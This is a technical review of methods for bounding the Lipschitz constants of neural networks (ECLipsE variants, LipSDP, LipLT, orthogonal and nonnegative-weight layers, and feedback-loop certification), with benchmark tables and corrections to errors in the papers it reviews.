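- **ECLipsE-GC** gives each unit k its own multiplier, 2c divided by the sum of |E_i(k, j)| over j. It relies on Gershgorin's theorem, by which a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.
- **ECLipsE-GCS** does the same after rescaling the rows and columns of E_i, for example by its diagonal entries.
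- **ECLipsE-Shift** puts the diagonal of ¼E_i into Λ_i⁻¹ directly and covers the rest with a multiple, above 1, of its largest singular value.

In the diagonal network, E_1 is diagonal, so ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 finds the multipliers 2/9 and 2 and gives the exact bound of 3. ECLipsE-Shift fails on this network because nothing remains off the diagonal and M_1 becomes 0. In the cancelling network, ECLipsE-GC gives the bound √(2/c), which is 1.41 at c = 1, the same as ECLipsE-Fast, and approaches 1 as c approaches 2.

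Larger values of c can tighten or loosen the bound. For ECLipsE-SN, the eigenvalues of M_i lie between c(2 − c)/‖E_i‖ and 2c/‖E_i‖. Raising c shortens the short half-axes of the ellipsoid but lengthens the longest one. This tightens the bound if the next layer responds little to the longest direction. In the diagonal network, c = 1.8 lengthens one half-axis from 3 to 5 and shortens the other to 1.67. The bound falls from 6.55 to 5, which is LipSDP-Layer's value. If every layer responds most to the longest direction, the bound can exceed the layer product.

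The best c depends on later layers, so no formula that uses only the current layer can find it. Syed and Hu use the same c in every layer, try several values and keep the smallest bound. Every c in the allowed range gives a true upper bound, so the certificate remains valid. A weighted average of two valid choices of Λ_i⁻¹ is also valid.

### Tests on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani tested their methods on random ReLU networks with four inputs, one output, 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. They rescaled every weight matrix to a norm between 0.4 and 1.8, and stopped any method that took over 15 minutes on a 12-core laptop. They also computed θ, with a program they call CPLip. For networks with 20 neurons per layer, the bounds as fractions of the layer product are:

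| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast | θ as printed | θ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.460 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.444 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.420 | 0.841 |
| 20 | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.397 | 0.794 |

The printed values of θ are too small. With two weight matrices and a ReLU between them, θ must be at least half the layer product and at least as large as the LipSDP-Layer bound, but the printed values are below both. They are almost exactly half the LipSDP-Layer bound at every depth and width, which suggests a missing factor of 2. The paper's conclusion that CPLip gives the most accurate estimates on small networks depends on this error. After doubling, θ lies between LipSDP-Layer and ECLipsE-Fast, and all three agree to within about 0.5%.

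CPLip's running time is also misleading. It rose from 0.1 seconds at ten layers to 159 seconds at twenty, roughly in proportion to the number of cut patterns, so the program probably lists them all. The recursion over the last cut avoids listing them.

For deeper networks with 80 neurons per layer, the fractions of the layer product and the running times are:

| Layers | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
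|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.878 (125 s) |
| 30 | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) | no result | 0.861 (393 s) |
| 50 | 0.670 (82 s) | 0.823 (0.09 s) | no result | no result |
| 100 | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) | no result | no result |

The running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grow about linearly with depth. For n hidden layers of w neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that a standard solver needs on the order of n⁴w⁴ operations for LipSDP and nw⁴ for ECLipsE. ECLipsE-Fast needs on the order of nw³. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers and a 30-minute limit, it took 388 seconds at 150 neurons per layer and 1,387 seconds at 200, and did not finish at 300. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000 neurons per layer.

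The usual alternative for such networks is to split them into sub-networks and multiply their bounds. At 50 layers and 150 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron on five sub-networks gave a bound of 0.758 times the layer product in 451 seconds, compared with 0.744 in 388 seconds for ECLipsE. LipSDP-Layer on five sub-networks gave 0.873 in 93 seconds, compared with 0.868 in 0.4 seconds for ECLipsE-Fast. Passing a matrix from layer to layer was therefore tighter and faster than multiplying the bounds of sub-networks. LipDiff, which solves LipSDP by first-order optimisation of an eigenvalue, gave bounds between 1.7 and 156 times the layer product for the networks with 80 neurons.

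These random networks are unusual, however, because their matrices must stretch nearly the same directions most. For large square matrices with independent entries of mean zero, random-matrix theory predicts that θ is 0.16 of the layer product at ten layers, but here the doubled θ is 0.91 of it at ten layers and 100 neurons. This is probably because the weights have a mean well above or below zero, which would make every hidden matrix stretch the direction (1, 1, …, 1) most. Such a mean would also explain why the gains shrink with width. At 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's fraction rises from 0.62 for 20 neurons to 0.91 for 1,000, as random deviations from the mean average out. If so, the tests show how the methods behave when the layers are aligned, where any method has least to gain.

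Syed and Hu used the same code to generate their random networks. Their ECLipsE-Fast values match those of Xu and Sivaranjani for 100 neurons, so we can combine the two sets of results as fractions of the layer product:

| Layers | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC | ECLipsE-GCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

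At 100 layers, ECLipsE-GC closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE. It also runs faster than ECLipsE-Fast, because it sums rows instead of computing a largest singular value. ECLipsE-Shift improves on ECLipsE-Fast by less than 1%, and raising c to 1.3 worsens the ECLipsE-SN bound.

The advantage of ECLipsE-GC may also come from the way these networks are built. If all entries of E_i have the same sign and its rows have similar sums, each row sum is close to ‖E_i‖ and Gershgorin's theorem loses little. With mixed signs, the sums of absolute values can be much larger than the norm. Syed and Hu's results for three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits fit this explanation. ECLipsE-Fast gives bounds between 18.8 and 19.9 for these networks, and the other methods change them by the following percentages:

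| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-SN | ECLipsE-GC | ECLipsE-GCS | ECLipsE-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.4% | −3.0% | −5.7% | −7.8% |
| 200 | −1.9% | +4.7% | −1.9% | −3.2% |
| 300 | −3.8% | +6.8% | −1.5% | −5.4% |
| 400 | −4.4% | +7.3% | 0% | −5.0% |

ECLipsE-GC is worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four trained networks. ECLipsE-Shift is best on all four, by 3% to 8%. Setting c = 1.3 improves ECLipsE-SN on these networks, so the trained layers seem less aligned than the random ones.

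### Restricting the input region

LipSDP and the methods above ignore the biases, so none of them can give a bound below the coordinate-wise bound K. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses the biases by bounding the Lipschitz constant only on a ball of inputs with centre z and radius δ. The square root of the k-th diagonal entry of E_i, the matrix passed from layer to layer, is a Lipschitz bound for the input of unit k in layer i. On the ball, that input stays within δ√E_i(k, k) of its value at z. This interval limits the slopes that the unit can have. A ReLU has slope 1 if its interval contains only positive numbers and slope 0 if it contains only negative numbers.

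The recursion then needs a version for slopes between any limits α and β, which can differ from unit to unit. The slope inequality for a unit is (e − αd)(βd − e) ≥ 0, where d is the change in its input. Let A and B be the diagonal matrices of the lower and upper limits in layer i. The same elimination as before gives

- X_{i−1} = M_{i−1} + W_iᵀAΛ_iBW_i
- M_i = Λ_i − ¼Λ_i(A + B)W_iX_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀ(A + B)Λ_i

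With A = 0 and B = I, this is ECLipsE's recursion. The argument is not circular, because the bounds on the first layer's inputs depend only on W_1, and each later layer uses slope limits the algorithm has already established.

On the ball with centre 3 and radius 0.5, the inputs of the cancelling network's two units lie in [2.5, 3.5] and [1.5, 2.5], so both slopes are 1. The network is therefore affine on the ball, with matrix W_2W_1 = 0, and the local bound of 0 is exact. If all the slopes in a layer are fixed like this, the algorithm merges the matrices on either side of that layer.

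Xu and Sivaranjani offer three ways to choose the multipliers. The "Acc" version solves a semidefinite program with one multiplier per unit. The "Fast" version solves one with a single multiplier for the layer and, unlike ECLipsE-Fast, takes the next weight matrix into account. The "CF" version uses a closed formula but first widens each non-negative slope range [α, β] to [0, β]. It therefore benefits from units that are always off, but treats a ReLU that is always on as undecided unless the whole layer is fixed.

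The paper proves that narrower slope ranges never loosen the bound if we choose all the multipliers jointly. The proof does not cover choosing them layer by layer.

The first experiments used random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, and a ball of radius 1. The Acc version was about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron and sometimes clearly tighter. The Fast version matched LipSDP-Layer, and the CF version was slightly tighter than ECLipsE-Fast. θ, listed as AAO, was looser than every method except LipDiff, the reverse of its place in the 2024 results, and gave no result within ten minutes for networks with 20 or more layers.

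The next experiment tests how the bounds depend on the radius, using a network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units and a layer product of 3.07 × 10^10. The norm of the gradient at the centre of the ball is 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the local constant. As the radius fell from 5 to 1/3125, all three bounds fell by many orders of magnitude. The Acc version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and the Fast version at 1/125, and both came close to the gradient norm at the smallest radii. These two bounds are therefore nearly exact, but only for very small changes to the input.

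The largest reported gains need more caution. On random networks with ELU activations, the Acc version gave bounds more than 10^7 times smaller than those from LipSDP-Neuron on ten-layer blocks for one network and 10^9 times smaller for another. The paper attributes this to an output that is nearly flat on the ball. But the paper's explicit slope limits for the ELU are wrong. For negative inputs t, the slope is γe^t, where γ is the function's scale, while the paper gives γ as both limits. If γ = 1, the formula treats every unit as the identity. The tanh formula is also wrong when the interval contains 0, since it misses the largest slope, 1. The paper's general rule, which takes the smallest and largest slope on the interval, is sound. The ELU results are certificates only if the program follows this rule.

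If a local bound L holds on a ball of radius ε around the input, it certifies a radius no larger than the smaller of ε and the margin divided by L√2. On a network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU units, trained on handwritten digits with a penalty on the size of the gradient, the layer product is 236. The local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the layer product did, though the same doubt about the ELU formula applies.

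### Networks inside a feedback loop

When a network controls a machine, the two form a loop in which the machine's state is the network's input and the network's output changes the state. The small-gain test, a standard test of whether small disturbances in such a loop die out, replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound. Like a block constant, this bound discards information about direction. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) keep that information by continuing the recursion into the analysis of the machine.

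Some methods replace the bound ‖w‖² ≤ L²‖v‖², where v and w are changes in the network's input and output, with a general quadratic inequality in v and w. The small-gain test is the special case where the inequality weighs all directions equally and contains no products of v and w. A fast method such as ECLipsE-Fast first chooses the multipliers for all layers but the last, then compresses those layers recursively into one matrix. The size of the remaining inequality depends only on the machine's equations and the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth.

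The starting matrix need not be the identity either. Wang and colleagues can begin the recursion with a matrix that gives more weight to some input directions than to others, and they alternate between updating this matrix and updating the rest of the certificate. Using a looser method for the earlier layers, such as ECLipsE-Fast, saves time and memory but usually makes the loop's final stability condition harder to satisfy.

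## What tighter constants are worth in use

For a fixed network, halving the Lipschitz bound doubles the certified radius. Researchers usually measure the benefit by certified accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

Accuracy under attack limits how much a tighter Lipschitz bound can help. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in many small steps for a change of size at most ε that makes the network misclassify an image. If it finds one, no valid certificate for that image can reach ε, so certified accuracy at ε cannot exceed accuracy under attack. In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, an ordinary network for handwritten digits classifies 99.0% of images correctly, but only 45.4% when PGD can change each image by up to 1.58. Even the exact Lipschitz constant could not certify more than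 45.4% of the images at that radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* also concludes that a better estimate of the constant is not enough for ordinary networks, because nothing in their training moved the decision boundary away from the data.

### Putting the bound into the training loss

Fazlyab and colleagues therefore use their bound, LipLT, during training. Their loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that rewards a larger certified radius on each correctly classified image. The radius r(x) is the smallest of several ratios, one for each rival class, so its gradient depends on one class at a time. They replace it with a smooth version,

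r_t(x) = −(1/t) ln Σ_i exp(−t (z_y − z_i)/L_i), summed over the rival classes i.

The smooth radius never exceeds r(x), and with K classes it falls short by at most ln(K−1)/t. In the cat, dog and fox example, the ratios are 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for fox. With t = 10, the smooth radius is 0.287 instead of 0.3, and 88% of its gradient comes from fox and 12% from dog.

The bounds L_i must be differentiable, because training has to lower them as well as widen the margins. Norms of matrix products are differentiable whenever the largest singular value is unique. If v and u are the input and output directions that W_2W_1 stretches most, the derivative of ‖W_2W_1‖ with respect to W_2 is u(W_1v)ᵀ. LipSDP would require solving a semidefinite program at every training step, which is hard even for small networks. The bounds should also be tight, since a loose bound understates every radius and the extra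 term then restricts the network more than necessary.

LipLT needs 28 norms for a network with seven weight layers, while the layer product needs 7. Fazlyab and colleagues keep the power method's vectors from one training step to the next. Because the weights change little in a step, a few iterations are enough to update each norm, though the final certificates still need fully converged norms. The number of class pairs is a bigger obstacle. The 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet form 19,900 pairs, and Fazlyab and colleagues list the computation this requires among their method's limitations.

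### What the training achieved

The table gives percentages of test images at radius 1.58 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 36/255 ≈ 0.14 for the other two data sets. GloRo trains with the layer product, and Local-Lip uses bounds that hold near each image. In AOL and SLL networks, every layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1.

| Data set | Method | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
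| MNIST | Ordinary training | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| | Local-Lip | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| | LipLT | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| | AOL, medium size | 71.1 | not reported | 63.8 |
| | LipLT | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary training | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
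| | Local-Lip with MaxMin | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| | SLL, small size | 26.6 | not reported | 19.5 |
| | LipLT | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

LipLT's certified accuracy is 13 percentage points higher than GloRo's on MNIST and 6 points higher on CIFAR-10, with networks of the same type and size. The two methods also use different losses, so the gain can't be attributed to the bound alone. On MNIST, certified accuracy is still 25 points below accuracy under attack, so a tighter certificate for the same network could raise it by at most that much.

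Fazlyab and colleagues describe their Tiny-ImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, but in their own table it is 5 points below the best. A loose bound is not the main problem, because the network gets only 23.0% right under attack, and even a perfect certificate would leave it below the 23.4% that Local-Lip certifies. Training reduced the network's clean accuracy by a third.

The constants themselves show how much of the gain comes from each part of the method. For the MNIST network, the average bounds on the difference between two class scores are:

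| | From one bound for the whole output, times √2 | Computed for each pair of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 2,760 | 266 |
| LipLT | 420 | 64 |

On this network, treating the layers jointly reduces the bound about as much as treating each pair of classes separately, and doing both reduces it 43-fold. With the average bound, certifying a radius of 1.58 requires two scores to differ by 101 using LipLT and by 420 using the pairwise layer product. The layer product certifies barely 1% of the images at that radius. The comparison favours LipLT because training lowered LipLT's bound but not the layer product. A network trained to have a small layer product would narrow the gap.

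Semidefinite programs can also be used in training if they are made to need less computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) imposes a bound on the whole network and reports a certified constant of 10.3 on MNIST, compared with 140.6 for an ordinary network, and test accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 96.5%. The cross-entropy on the training data doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, which suggests smaller margins, so the certified radii probably grew by less than the factor of 14 between the constants.

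### If every layer is orthogonal

A rival approach is to remove the slack by making every weight matrix square and orthogonal. Such matrices preserve lengths, and so do their products, so every product of norms in θ is 1 and θ equals the layer product. The coordinate-wise bound K is also 1, because it includes the pattern with every unit on. No bound that uses only the weights can then improve on the layer product, and for a ReLU network the value 1 is exact if some input switches on every unit.

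Training seems to lead towards this case. According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, several kinds of layer that only cap the Lipschitz constant, including AOL and SLL, end up nearly orthogonal. Their own networks keep the matrices exactly orthogonal. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative), and this exponential is always orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. The errors from the missing terms would slowly make the matrices less orthogonal and invalidate the certificate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch (a full pass through the training data).

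Preserving distances restricts the architecture. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. They therefore drop convolutions, move some channels by one position in each direction, and use the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Their activation is a variant of the absolute value, which loses no length.

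With this design they train networks of one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-based systems had at most 32 million. They report state-of-the-art clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, which the LipLT experiments did not include, they improve on earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8 percentage points at radius 1. LipLT's small lead on CIFAR-10 in 2023 was over orthogonal and nearly orthogonal networks much smaller than these.

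Some slack can remain where the width changes. A matrix that widens the signal can preserve the length of every input, but one that narrows it can do so only for some inputs. Dividing both matrices of the cancelling network by √2 gives each a norm of 1, so the layer product is 1, but the network's true constant and θ are both ½.

Orthogonal layers may also reduce accuracy. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks six kinds of Lipschitz layer by clean accuracy over many tasks. Sandwich layers come first with an average rank of 2.0, while orthogonal layers average 3.4, a statistically significant difference. Sandwich layers satisfy LipSDP's condition by construction. That condition couples the weights on the two sides of an activation, so one matrix can have a norm above 1 if the other compensates. The ranking suggests that joint bounds may be more useful for designing layers than for certifying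 finished networks, though it doesn't cover certified accuracy.

### Nonnegative weights

When no weight is negative and the activations act on each coordinate separately, ‖W_m···W_1‖ is a valid Lipschitz bound, so one norm replaces the sum over cuts. Neacșu, Ciubotaru and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Robust Complex-Valued Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, extend this to complex-valued networks. Each weight matrix is a nonnegative matrix combined with phase shifts, which rotate numbers in the complex plane. The first layer can rotate each input separately and the last layer each output, but a layer in between must rotate all its signals by the same angle. These rotations don't change the norm of the product, so the bound is the norm of the product of the nonnegative matrices.

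One training method keeps a Lipschitz bound, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, below a target. After each gradient step, it projects the weights back onto the set where all entries are nonnegative and the norm is below the target. If the other layers stay fixed, the constraint is convex in the weights of one layer, so the method corrects one layer at a time.

The task is to remove noise from music recordings with a five-layer network. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better, for three activations. The attack is a gradient-based search for the most damaging small change.

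| Activation | Unconstrained, clean | Constrained, clean | Unconstrained, attacked | Constrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU on real and imaginary parts | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 25.4 |
| ζ/(1+\|ζ\|) | 29.5 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| Scaled \|ζ\|ζ/(1+\|ζ\|²) | 30.2 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 28.7 |

The constraints lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.2 to 2.4 decibels on clean input and raise it by 1.8 to 6.6 decibels under attack. All three constrained networks have a Lipschitz constant below 1. The unconstrained networks have layer products between 73 and 335, but their true constants may be far smaller. The experiment changes the signs of the weights and the size of the constant together, so it does not isolate the effect of nonnegativity. The attack figures also need some caution, because for two of the constrained networks the mean squared error is lower under attack than on clean input,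 even though the signal-to-noise ratio is worse.

A network with nonnegative weights can compute the same function as a signed one if it carries both x and −x. Any signed matrix W equals A − B, where A holds the positive entries and B the sizes of the negative ones. The matrix [A B; B A] has no negative entries and sends (x, −x) to (Wx, −Wx). ABBA networks, another design from Neacșu and Pesquet's group, are named after this block pattern. An odd activation such as tanh keeps the second half of the signal equal to minus the first, so the doubled network computes the same function as the signed one. But A + B is |W|, and the bound for the doubled network is the absolute-value bound, ‖ |W_m|···|W_1| ‖. Doubling therefore allows weights of any sign, but the bound is tight only if training keeps that norm small.

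### Networks in feedback loops

A Lipschitz bound can also help certify a machine that a neural network controls. Wang and colleagues certify the incremental gain of the loop formed by the machine and its controller, which compares two runs under different disturbances. If the gain is at most √γ, the total squared difference between the outputs is at most γ times the total squared difference between the disturbances, plus a term for different starting states. Their certificate also guarantees that any two runs approach each other when there are no disturbances. The runs may still not settle at a fixed point, and the paper includes an example where they don't.

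They combine the same Lipschitz methods with the small-gain test and with their own method, which keeps information about direction. For a machine with five state variables and networks with 50 neurons per layer, the certified gains are:

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full semidefinite program | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
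| Small-gain test with EP-LipSDP | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Small-gain test with ECLipsE-GC | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |
| Directional method with EP-LipSDP | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Directional method with ECLipsE-GC | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |

LipDiff solves EP-LipSDP, the eigenvalue form of LipSDP. The computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, on networks of up to 250,000 neurons. At the largest size, ECLipsE took more than an hour, and only the closed formulas gave a result.

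For this machine, keeping the direction helps about as much as using a tighter constant. The directional method with ECLipsE-SN, the loosest bound in the tests, gives gains of about 9.2 at 20, 60 and 100 layers. The small-gain test with EP-LipSDP, the tightest, gives gains between 9.2 and 9.8. For a machine with a single state variable, the small-gain test does better at 20 layers, with a gain of 7.40 compared with 8.60 for the directional method. A single state leaves little directional information to keep, so the tighter constant matters more.

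Wang and colleagues also simulate a 12-kilogram spacecraft docking with another. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a correction to a standard controller, and each thruster's force can be off by 5%. The full semidefinite program certifies a gain of 1.15 from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity. Depending on the Lipschitz bound used, the small-gain test gives between 1.79 and 2.10, and the directional method gives between 1.23 and 1.48. The directional method therefore certifies a lower gain with the loosest Lipschitz bound than the small-gain test does with the tightest.

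### The worst input sets the constant

A global constant has to cover the steepest part of the network, even if it lies far from the input in question. The function

f(x) = x + 99 ReLU(x − 10) − 99 ReLU(x − 11)

has slope 1 everywhere except between 10 and 11, where its slope is 100. If its sign decides the class, the input x = 1 lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary. The exact Lipschitz constant is 100, so it certifies a radius of only 0.01. Fazlyab and colleagues name this as a limitation of LipLT, and it applies to every global bound. A bound that holds only near the input can avoid the problem, at the price of a separate computation for each input.

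An exact constant can certify too little even if the slope is the same everywhere. Take two inputs, apply the absolute value to each, and use the score

s(x) = (|x_1| + |x_2| − 1)/√2.

Both weight matrices preserve lengths as far as their shapes allow, and the score's gradient has length 1 wherever it exists. At the point (3, 0) the score is √2, so the certified radius is 1.41, but the nearest point of the boundary is (1, 0), at distance 2. The certified radius is smaller because the score grows at its maximum rate only along the diagonals, while the shortest path to the boundary runs along an axis. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes classifiers designed so that the score equals the distance to the boundary, which makes the certified radius exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction.
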